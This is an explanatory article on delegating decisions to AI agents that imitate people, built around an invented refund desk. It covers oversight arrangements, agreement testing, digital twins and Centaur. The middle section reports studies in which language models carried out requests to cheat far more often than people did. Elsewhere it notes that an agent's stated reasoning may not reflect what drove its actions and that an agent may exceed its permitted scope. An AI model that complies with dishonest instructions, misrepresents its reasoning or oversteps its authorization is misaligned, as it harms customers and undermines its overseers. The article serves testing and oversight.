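# AI agents that imitate human decisions in real time, and the risks of delegating to them without oversight

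## What it means for an agent to imitate human decisions in real time

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions in a loop until it meets a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use tools such as database queries, email accounts and payment systems to interact with other systems. Agents can write code, answer customers or order stock, and companies now also let them make decisions that employees used to make. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and delegation means giving the agent the authority to decide and act for that principal.

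Vendors sell such systems as "agentic AI". IBM's *What is agentic AI?* defines the term as a system that can accomplish a specific goal "with limited supervision" and that consists of agents which "mimic human decision-making to solve problems in real time". *Agentic AI*, a page by the advertising-technology company Criteo, repeats this wording almost verbatim. There is no standard definition, however, and others leave out the imitation of people. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition (systems that accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf) alongside Anthropic's (language models that direct their own processes and use of tools), and neither mentions it. Red Hat's *What is agentic AI?* defines the term by minimal human intervention. Stryker, who wrote the IBM page, defines it in a second article, *Agentic AI*, by autonomous work on a user's behalf.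 Still, the claim about mimicry matters most to an employer who wants to replace a clerk, because it suggests that the decisions will stay the same.

### What "mimic" could mean

Suppose a shop has a clerk who reads complaints, looks up the orders and decides whether to refund customers, and it gives that job to an agent. The agent might mimic the clerk's answers, so that given the same hundred complaints, it would pay the ones the clerk would have paid. It might only fill the clerk's role, clearing the queue by issuing refunds and refusals whether or not the clerk would have agreed with them. Or it might reason as the clerk does, giving weight to the same facts for the same reasons.

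An agent can fill a person's role without making the decisions that person would make. Red Hat compares an agent to an intern who works around the clock, and elsewhere to an "employee", but these comparisons describe its role, and an intern can hold a job while deciding badly. An agent can also make the same decisions as a person for different reasons. Suppose a clerk refuses refunds on worn shoes because the photographs show wear, while the agent refuses them because complaints about worn shoes tend to be short. The two agree on case after case until an honest customer sends a short complaint about a real defect, and the agent refuses a refund the clerk would have approved. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't help much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the reasoning an agent prints may not reflect what drove its actions.

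IBM's definition establishes none of the three. It states an aim, and the page gives no comparison with people and no error rate. IBM's account of how an agent decides even suggests something other than imitation, because the agent evaluates several possible actions and picks the "optimal" one by efficiency, accuracy and predicted outcomes. Such an agent will decide differently from the clerk wherever the clerk's choice is not optimal by those measures. For example, it may not be lenient with a regular customer who is one day past the deadline, even though the shop likes the clerk's leniency.

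In what follows, decision mimicry means making the decisions that a person in the same role would make, whether or not the agent reaches them in a similar way. This sense is useful for delegation because an employer can test it by comparing the agent's decisions with a person's on the same cases.

### Acting before anyone looks

In the strict sense, an agent acts in real time when it decides as events arrive and its action takes effect before anyone would ordinarily review it. Someone judging a delegation should care more about this timing than about how fresh the agent's data is, which is what IBM mostly means by "real time". IBM's examples include a trading bot that reads live stock prices and a vehicle that steers by GPS and sensor readings, and its *What is agentic automation?* describes decisions that draw on real-time data and context.

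An agent acts in real time if its decisions take effect as soon as it makes them, however long it takes to decide. An agent that spends twenty minutes on one claim and then sends the money is acting in real time, while one that drafts 600 refunds in a minute for a manager to release at five o'clock is not. The manager can delete a mistaken refund from the list before it goes out, but once an agent has sent the money, the shop has to get it back from the customer.

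Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing cannot settle everything beforehand. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and some of the checking has to happen while the agent runs. This makes the timing matter more, because in a real-time arrangement nobody is ordinarily checking during that time.

### What "limited supervision" covers

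At least three arrangements fit IBM's phrase. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, so the money moves only after the invented clerk presses a button. With a human on the loop, the agent pays while a person watches and can step in. In the third arrangement, no human is involved, and a bad refund may go unnoticed until an accountant finds it at the end of the quarter.

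The term "human in the loop" is used loosely, partly because it comes from several fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds that many systems with this label are "AI-in-the-loop", meaning that a person makes the decisions and the software advises. Once agents can execute actions themselves, authority shifts to them, and people handle only exceptions and high-risk cases. A claims clerk, for example, goes from reading suggestions and making the decisions to seeing only the claims that an agent has flagged.

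Sources disagree about whether a human in the loop or a human on the loop protects better. Most interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) regard the human in the loop as the current default, and many expect a move to the human on the loop as confidence grows, which treats approval as the stricter safeguard. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that separates the two by role instead of strictness. A person in the loop is "constitutive", meaning that the process yields no output without them, while a person on the loop is "corrective", meaning that they stand outside the process but can change or override its output. On this account, only the corrective role is oversight proper, because someone who must approve every output is part of the process and oversees nothing if they approve out of routine. The point about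 routine seems right, but it doesn't justify ranking the corrective role higher in general. An approver who reads a $2,000 claim and refuses it prevents the shop from losing the money, which a person on the loop can no longer do once the payment has cleared. Much depends on whether approvers read what they approve, and reviewers do miss errors.

What the person sees also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several roles for the person, including setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream and investigating afterwards. It notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. For example, a person might rightly approve a plan to refund a cracked kettle, but the agent might then enter $800 instead of $80.

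Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale, with five levels named after the user's role:

- The operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- The collaborator plans and works alongside it.
- The consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- The approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off on a consequential action.
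- The observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines from a distance. Feng and colleagues add the argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a mediocre one run unsupervised. An employer therefore needs to consider more than the model's capability when deciding how much supervision to keep.

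Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the company's public programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. This looks like a shift from being in the loop, where people approve actions beforehand, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. The figures cover one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and having a human in the loop "in some way" is a looser test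 than approval before the agent acts. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about other settings, such as a refund desk.

### The agent's cycle

Underneath, the machinery is simple. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Each pass through the loop has four steps: the agent observes, chooses, acts through a tool, and records the result. (IBM's version has more stages, with separate entries for reasoning, goal setting and learning.)

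At the invented refund desk, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, decides to look up the order, queries the database and adds the result to its working record: one kettle, $80, delivered four days ago. On the second pass, it fetches the returns policy. On the third, it calls the payment tool and receives a confirmation. Then it writes to the customer, and the loop ends. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which change something. Only the third pass moved money. The loop needs an exit condition, such as a reply that calls no further tool, an error, or a maximum number of turns.

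An agent makes progress over a long task by recording its results. IBM's *Agentic AI vs. generative AI* describes memory that lets an agent use previous results, and feedback that lets it retry, change its plan or ask for human input when it cannot proceed reliably. Passing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation. Recording results also allows error propagation, the reuse of a wrong result as if it were right. If the first lookup returns another customer's order, the agent treats that order as fact in every later pass.

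Several agents can also share a task. Orchestration means dividing the task among the agents and passing results between them, often through a supervising agent. In the pattern that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks the task into parts as it goes, hands them to worker models and combines the results. In the invented shop, one worker might check the order, another read the policy and a third make the payment, while a supervisor collects their findings and decides. OpenAI describes the same arrangement with a "manager" at the centre, and also a decentralised one in which agents hand the whole case to one another as equals. It advises getting as much as possible out of a single agent first, because extra agents add complexity and overhead. Extra agents also create more points where one agent relies on another's output, and the way they are connected affects how far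 a mistake spreads.

### Discretion and fixed rules

Shops automated refunds long before language models. A fixed rule might be to pay any claim under $50 made within thirty days of delivery. Anyone can work out how that rule applies to a given claim. Delegating discretion is more like telling an agent to pay when the complaint is reasonable, which leaves the agent to decide what counts as reasonable.

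OpenAI's guide uses payment fraud to contrast agents with traditional rules engines. A rules engine works like a checklist, while an agent works more like a "seasoned investigator" who weighs context and may spot fraud even when nobody has broken a clear rule. The guide also gives refund approval as an example of the nuanced judgement that suits agents. Discretion is useful here because the fixed rule above pays a cheat who claims $49 every week but refuses a loyal customer on day thirty-one.

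The shop can no longer check the policy by reading it. In *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, Boinodiris and Parker write that humans used to design a system's control logic, the part that determines what happens next, but in an agent a language model generates it. Red Hat concedes that nobody can precisely predict an agent's actions. The shop can learn how its agent uses discretion only by looking at the decisions it makes.

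Most sensible designs mix the two. Stryker would leave security and calculations to deterministic code, and OpenAI would require human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent grows. A principal also has to decide on the authorization scope, the set of actions it permits, which can be narrower than what the agent is technically able to do. If the invented shop permits refunds up to $200 but the payment tool accepts up to $5,000, whether the agent stays within the $200 limit depends on how it interprets its instructions.

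### What changes at the refund desk

Suppose the shop's clerk pays 12 refunds an hour, its agent pays 600, and the average refund is $80. Normally 1% of its refunds are wrong, meaning the shop did not owe the money, and these also average $80.

| Invented refund desk, normal running | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds per hour | 12 | 600 |
| Time between refunds | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Money paid per hour | $960 | $48,000 |
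| Wrong refunds per hour | 0.12 | 6 |
| Money wrongly paid per hour | $9.60 | $480 |
| Time between wrong refunds | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

The agent works fifty times as fast as the clerk and is no more error-prone. A person approving each refund would have six seconds to do it, so a single reviewer would have to either slow the agent down or approve refunds with almost no scrutiny.

The shop would need fifty clerks to do the agent's work, and at the same error rate they would also make six mistakes an hour, but the mistakes would differ from clerk to clerk. If one clerk misreads a new returns policy, the misreading affects 12 refunds an hour, and a colleague may well notice. The agent is in effect fifty copies of one clerk, all with the same model and instructions, so a misreading affects every claim of that kind at once. Adding copies makes this worse, and IBM imagines systems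 of hundreds or even thousands of agents.

The clerk is also accountable for the work. A manager can ask why the clerk approved a claim, and a clerk who expects the question may hesitate over an unusual claim. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so accountability has to rest with people who may never have seen the refund. Boinodiris and Parker write that once the human moves from in the loop to on the loop, whoever signs off on the use of the agent is accountable. Later in the same article, they spread accountability across the model's creators, those who adapt it, the deployers and the users. The shop would do better to hold the person who signs off accountable, since it can record that person's name before the agent issues any refunds.

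## Testing whether the agent decides as the person would

Before giving an agent any authority, an employer can test for decision mimicry by running the agent on cases that a person has already decided. At the invented refund desk, the shop gives the agent 1,000 past claims with the payment tool switched off and records whether it would have paid each one. The agent agrees with the clerk on 950 of them, or 95%, but it would have paid half of the fraudulent claims in the set, so the overall agreement rate is not enough reason to put it to work.

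### Replaying past cases

The test has four steps:

1. Replay past cases that are new to the agent, giving it only the information the person had at the time.
2. Measure how often the agent's decision matches the person's.
3. Ask the person to decide some of the same cases again, without seeing their first decisions, and measure how often they agree with themselves.
4. Sort the disagreements by type and estimate what each type would have cost.

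The first step is easy to get wrong because old records often contain the answer. An order marked "refunded" reveals the decision, and so does a note the clerk added afterwards. *Work Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems for professional work, recommends testing an imitation of a particular person on held-out cases (cases not used to build it) where the person decides "from comparable information". If the shop wrote the agent's instructions after studying March's claims, it should test the agent on April's.

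The third step is needed because people don't always repeat their own decisions. At 12 cases an hour, the clerk would need more than 80 hours to redo all 1,000, so the shop picks a random 200 and adds all 20 fraud cases. Several weeks later, the clerk makes the same decision in 194 of the 200 random cases (97%) and 18 of the 20 fraud cases (90%). Dividing the agent's rate of agreement with the clerk by the clerk's rate of repeating their own decisions gives 98% for claims overall and 56% for fraud.

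Researchers often report this ratio, but it can mislead. It is always higher than the raw agreement, so a reader who confuses the two will overrate the agent. An agent can also exceed the person's self-agreement, and so score above 100%, just by being more consistent than the person. If the clerk would pay a certain borderline claim eight times in ten, two separate decisions by the clerk match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an agent that always paid it would match the clerk 80% of the time.

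### Why 95% agreement can hide a failure

The shop's results look different once it separates the frauds, which later investigation confirmed and all of which the clerk had refused.

| Invented replay | Claims | Agent agrees with clerk | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All other claims | 980 | 940 | 95.9% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Fraud makes up 2% of the claims, so it can change overall agreement by at most two percentage points. Agreement would have been 96% if the agent had caught all 20 frauds and 94% if it had caught none, so the overall figure can't show whether the agent is good at detecting fraud.

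The total also looks better than it is because most decisions go the same way. The clerk paid 900 of the 1,000 claims, so a program that paid everybody would agree with the clerk 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that two deciders would reach by chance, given how often each of them pays:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

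The agent would have paid 886 claims, so pₑ is 0.9 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.114, or about 0.81, and kappa is about 0.74. The program that pays everybody has a kappa of zero. But kappa doesn't reveal the fraud problem either. It would be the same if the agent had caught every fraud and wrongly paid ten late returns instead, since both kinds of mistake are claims that the clerk refused and the agent paid.

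The shop needs to measure agreement separately within each group where a mistake would be serious. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models that play shoppers, requiring simulated behaviour to match real behaviour among buyers and among non-buyers separately. Without this requirement, a simulator can look realistic on average because its errors about buyers cancel out opposite errors about non-buyers.

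Estimates from small groups are uncertain, however. If the agent catches 10 of 20 frauds, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 30% to 70%. The interval for overall agreement is much narrower, from about 93.5% to 96.2%, so the less useful figure looks more reliable. The shop could add older frauds to the test. If the test included 200 frauds and the agent still caught half, the interval for its catch rate would narrow to between 43% and 57%.

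The last step is to sort the 50 disagreements. Each fraud costs the invented shop $80. When the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer complains, and the shop spends $10 on staff time before paying what it would have paid anyway.

| Invented disagreements | Cases | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a fraudulent claim | 10 | $80 | $800 |
| Agent refuses a claim that was a day or two late, which the clerk let through | 20 | $10 | $200 |
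| Agent misreads the photographs and refuses a valid claim | 12 | $10 | $120 |
| Agent pays a valid claim that the clerk refused by misreading the policy | 8 | $0 | $0 |

The ten frauds make up a fifth of the disagreements but 71% of the cost. They are about 1% of the refunds the agent would have paid, which is the error rate assumed earlier for normal operation. The table counts only the shop's costs. If the 12 customers with valid claims never complained, the shop would save money while those customers lost $960 in total. Someone should therefore decide beforehand whose losses count.

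Sorting by type also helps when the agent and the person are wrong equally often. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compares people with language models playing human personas, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. It separates correct, tempting wrong, other wrong and missing answers, because two groups with the same error rate can make quite different errors.

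### Matching a crowd and matching a person

An agent can pay as many claims as the clerk does and still pay the wrong ones. If it refused 100 of the 1,000 claims at random, it would match the clerk's refusal rate, agree with the clerk on about 82% of cases, and catch about two of the 20 frauds. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this argument about surveys in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*. If researchers shuffled a model's answers among the respondents, the averages would stay the same, but the answers would contain no information about what each respondent had said.

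Current models are fairly good at predicting how groups of people respond. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 a few examples and compared their predictions with real survey results. On opinion surveys, the total variation distance was about 0.06, meaning that about 6% of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. On new questions, it was under 0.04.

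Matching individuals is harder. Researchers have tried it with "digital twins", language models that receive a long record of one person's answers and then respond as that person. One public dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Wang and colleagues report that its original twins predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers on a retest. They also report that the twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

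In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They compared each person's answers with the twin's, and with those of models given less information about the person. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the two answers, with distance measured as a share of the scale's range. Correlation measures whether people who scored higher than others also had higher-scoring twins.

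| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only two percentage points above the 73% reached by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers reach 63%. The correlation improved more, but it is still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve this, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232, with GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce average effects but carried little information about which individuals departed from them.

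A better-known study is more favourable. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer questions as each of them. The original 2024 result became widely known as "85% accurate". *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later, and that simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70% on the same measure.

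In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues use Claude Opus 5.5 and report raw figures for the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. With demographic facts alone, the model matched 60.4% of people's answers, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%). With the interview and other survey answers, it matched 72.8%, while people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. These simulations agreed with the real person more often (73%) than with a generic simulation (64%). In Peng's study, by contrast, the twins were closer to the generic model than to the person.

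Different models may explain part of this, but the questions differed too. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, while the General Social Survey covers subjects that also come up in a long interview about someone's life. Park and colleagues removed duplicated questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

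They also had people play five economic games for real money, which is closer to a clerk's work than an opinion survey is. Adding interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice in each game for everyone, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Training a smaller model on other players' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but the model gave nearly everyone the same answer, much like the program that pays every refund. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without capturing how those values affect behaviour under real incentives. A shop that wants to copy its clerk should therefore rely more on the clerk's actual decisions than on the clerk's description of them.

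None of these studies tested a system that handles a queue of claims, and a refund file contains more relevant facts than a personality questionnaire does. The studies are still good evidence that a system can have a high average score and yet predict an individual's judgement poorly.

### Centaur and its critics

Researchers can train a model on people's decisions instead of describing the people to it. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a large-scale example called Centaur. The researchers built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on records of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices.

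The researchers trained Centaur, a version of Llama, on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by averaging −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so a perfect predictor would score 0. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% for the person's actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. It also predicted better than plain Llama when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, or tested logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data.

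Most of this work predicted one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that acting alone is a separate skill. Their example is a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. Players mostly stick with the machine that has been paying and change some turns after the swap. A model that repeats the player's last choice predicts nearly every turn correctly, but when it plays by itself, it never changes machines.

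Centaur showed some of this weakness. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than plain Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, not from human players. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. The evidence from a third game is mixed. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it alone, its average score was close to people's, 54.12 against 52.78. But Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not show the pattern the game was designed to measure, that people explore more when they have more turns left. Both findings can be true, because players can earn similar scores with different strategies.

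The same problem can affect a refund test. Suppose a customer made three claims last year, and the clerk refused the first two as suspicious. If the replay shows the agent those refusals, it can refuse the third claim simply by copying the clerk. When the agent works alone, it may pay the first claim, and then the second and third will arrive with no refusals on file. For linked cases, the shop should replay the whole series and put the agent's own earlier decisions into the file.

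Other critics object to what Binz and colleagues concluded about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, and is therefore a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing behaviour is evidence of a shared process. Some direct evidence suggests that the process differs. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that tests by Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics complain it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed.

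An employer can accept much of this and still use such a model. Namazova and colleagues note that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and that a simulator of people could be just as useful without explaining their behaviour. But an employer who doesn't know why the agent agrees with the clerk has less reason to expect them to agree when the cases change.

### Unfamiliar cases

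Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was using the instructions it received. On the four tasks where it fitted people best, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the record of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. If Centaur had followed that order, it would have stopped resembling the human participants. With the instructions missing or misleading, it still predicted human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the record of choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relied on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. However, it predicted choices better with the original text, so the instructions had some effect, and four tasks are a small sample of 160.

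Ding compared this to an overprepared student in an email quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Such a student learns tricks for guessing the answers, which an exam of the same kind won't reveal. Likewise, a model can score well by using shortcuts if the test cases contain the same ones as the training cases.

Familiarity may also explain Centaur's successes. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes software that developed psychological theories from Centaur's simulated choices. These theories predicted real people's behaviour better than the established theories the software started from, plausibly because the experiments stayed close to Centaur's training data. The paper advises using human participants once experiments no longer resemble that data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which presents an optimistic view of such simulators,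 also says that researchers must continually calibrate them against new human data.

A shop can include unfamiliar cases in its test. It might keep every claim about one product, such as garden furniture, out of the agent's examples and then measure agreement on those claims. It can also use Liu and Ding's method by shortening the returns deadline in the agent's instructions from thirty days to fourteen and replaying the same claims. An agent that follows the policy will refuse claims made on day twenty, while one that has only learned that most claims get paid will keep paying them. For situations that have never come up, the shop has to write the cases itself and ask the clerk to decide them. Even then, the test measures agreement only on the cases the shop thought of.

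### Copying the person's biases

A perfect copy of the clerk would also copy the clerk's prejudices. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are in poor English, and the clerk pays 80% of these but 92% of equally valid claims in good English. An agent that did the same could agree with the clerk on every claim. An agent that paid 92% in both groups would be fairer, but its agreement would be at most 97.6%, because it would decide at least 24 claims differently from the clerk.

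Language models also have biases of their own, which can look human on the surface. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Before some questions, they added a cue that should not change what the product is worth, such as a remark that the buyer deserved a treat or was making an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often after cues about pleasure than after practical ones, as people tend to, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it after a pleasure cue.

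According to the theory of human choice being tested, a cue about pleasure makes people care more about quality and less about price. Varying price and quality separately made it possible to measure both changes in ten of the models. Both appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, and one of the two appeared in 62%. In the remaining 12%, both changes were the opposite of what the theory predicts. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of the cues.

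A model may therefore show a person's bias in one situation and not in the next. Peng and colleagues' twins also reproduced people's preference for the default option strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic experiment was in their training data. A shop can't assume that the agent either shares or lacks the clerk's biases.

To test the agent for bias, the shop can write pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's name or quality of English, and count how often the agent's decision changes. It should also give the pairs to the clerk, with the two claims in each pair in different batches so that the pairing isn't obvious. If the clerk's decisions change too, the clerk is a poor standard for this part of the job, and the shop should write down how it wants such claims handled.

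### When there is a correct answer

When someone can check the answer, a test should measure whether the agent is right rather than whether it imitates the person. A clerk may be wrong about whether a parcel arrived, whether a claim came within thirty days or whether a payment has already gone out, and an agent that copied those mistakes would be worse than one that got the facts right. *Work Agents* distinguishes professional competence, meaning the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgement the system represents.

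In the invented replay, the clerk had misread the policy in eight of the disagreements and the agent was right, so a shop that aimed for full agreement would train the agent to make the same mistakes. The 950 agreements may also include mistakes that the clerk and the agent share. The 20 frauds are only the ones the clerk caught, and if the clerk paid a few others that the agent would also have paid, the test counts those as successes. The shop should have a second person check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements against the evidence.

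Agents may also be more accurate than the people they imitate. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers, where the real people did not. They call this "hyper-rationality." It makes a twin less useful for simulating a survey respondent, but it helps when an agent has to work out a deadline.

Other decisions have no answer to look up. The clerk let through 20 claims that were a day or two late, and whether that was generous or careless depends on what the shop wants. *Work Agents* notes that two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records because they accept different trade-offs. If the shop values this clerk's leniency, agreement with the clerk is a fair measure. The shop could also ask a second experienced clerk to decide the same claims. If the two clerks agree on only 93% of the claims, some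 of the agent's 5% disagreement is probably the ordinary difference between competent people.

*Work Agents* suggests testing whether the agent has learned anything particular to the clerk by comparing it with a capable agent that simply knows the clerk's preferences. At the refund desk, the second agent might have one extra line in its instructions, telling it to forgive two days' lateness for regular customers. If it does as well as the agent that imitates the clerk, the shop should prefer it, because a manager can read that line and change it.

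### Refusing what a person would refuse

A replay contains only requests that were recorded. If a manager once asked the clerk to reject valid claims until the end of the month and the clerk refused, the refund database probably has no record of it. An agent could therefore match every recorded decision and still carry out an order that the clerk would have refused.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, also published in *Nature*, studied this in 13 experiments. In the main task, participants privately saw the result of a die roll and reported it for money, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six, so they could gain by lying. When they reported ten rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

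- When they had to write a rule for each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports.
- When they chose example data to train the machine on, about 50% did.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% did.

The researchers' explanation is that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without asking for it outright. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

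The researchers then compared human agents with language models. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and gave 975 others, acting as human agents, a financial incentive to comply. Both kinds of agent overwhelmingly followed requests for honest reports. When the instructions called for full cheating, people complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases across the die task and a second task about declaring income for tax. The models complied in about 95% of cases in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. People asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of other people in the die task, and for only slightly more in the tax task, so most of the difference came from how often the agents complied.

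Warnings reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. The researchers tried a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting it. They placed each one in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the person's request. The flat prohibition at the end of the request worked best, but someone has to write it for each task and know in advance which form of cheating to forbid.

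The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. Only a few cents were at stake, and a clerk with a job to lose might comply more or less often than an online participant. An employer can still reuse the design. The invented shop could write 50 instructions that a clerk ought to refuse, such as telling customers that a valid guarantee has expired, and give them to both the agent and some of its staff. The test should also include proper instructions that sound harsh, such as turning away a sympathetic customer who is three months late, because an agent that refused everything would pass a test containing only bad instructions.

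The shop should test its own ordinary instructions in the same way. "Keep refunds below 5% of sales" resembles the profit dial, since it sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent. The shop can replay the 1,000 claims with and without that sentence and check which claims the agent refuses only when the sentence is included. If any of those claims are valid, the instruction is leading the agent to refuse valid claims, which no manager explicitly told it to do.

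## Estimating how errors build up over a long run of steps

A replay of past claims scores one decision at a time, but some jobs need a long chain of decisions, each relying on earlier ones. Suppose the invented shop learns that some of its kettles are faulty and has its agent handle the whole recall alone. The agent spends 20 steps working out which batch is faulty, who bought from it and what the shop owes them. It then issues 80 refunds, one per step. Even if the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it will probably make at least one mistake in the 100 steps.

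### The compounding formula

If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, the agent completes the 20 preparatory steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and all 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Solving for n shows how long a run can be before the chance of a flawless one falls to a given level s:

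n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and an 80% chance of completing only about 22. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, stress that, encouragingly, this formula means small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer runs. At 99.9% accuracy, the agent would have an even chance of completing about 693 steps without an error.

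A check after each step has a similar effect. If it catches and repairs 80% of errors, the share of steps left with an error falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of 100 correct steps rises to about 82%.

| Steps in the run | Chance of no errors, 99% a step | The same, with a check that repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

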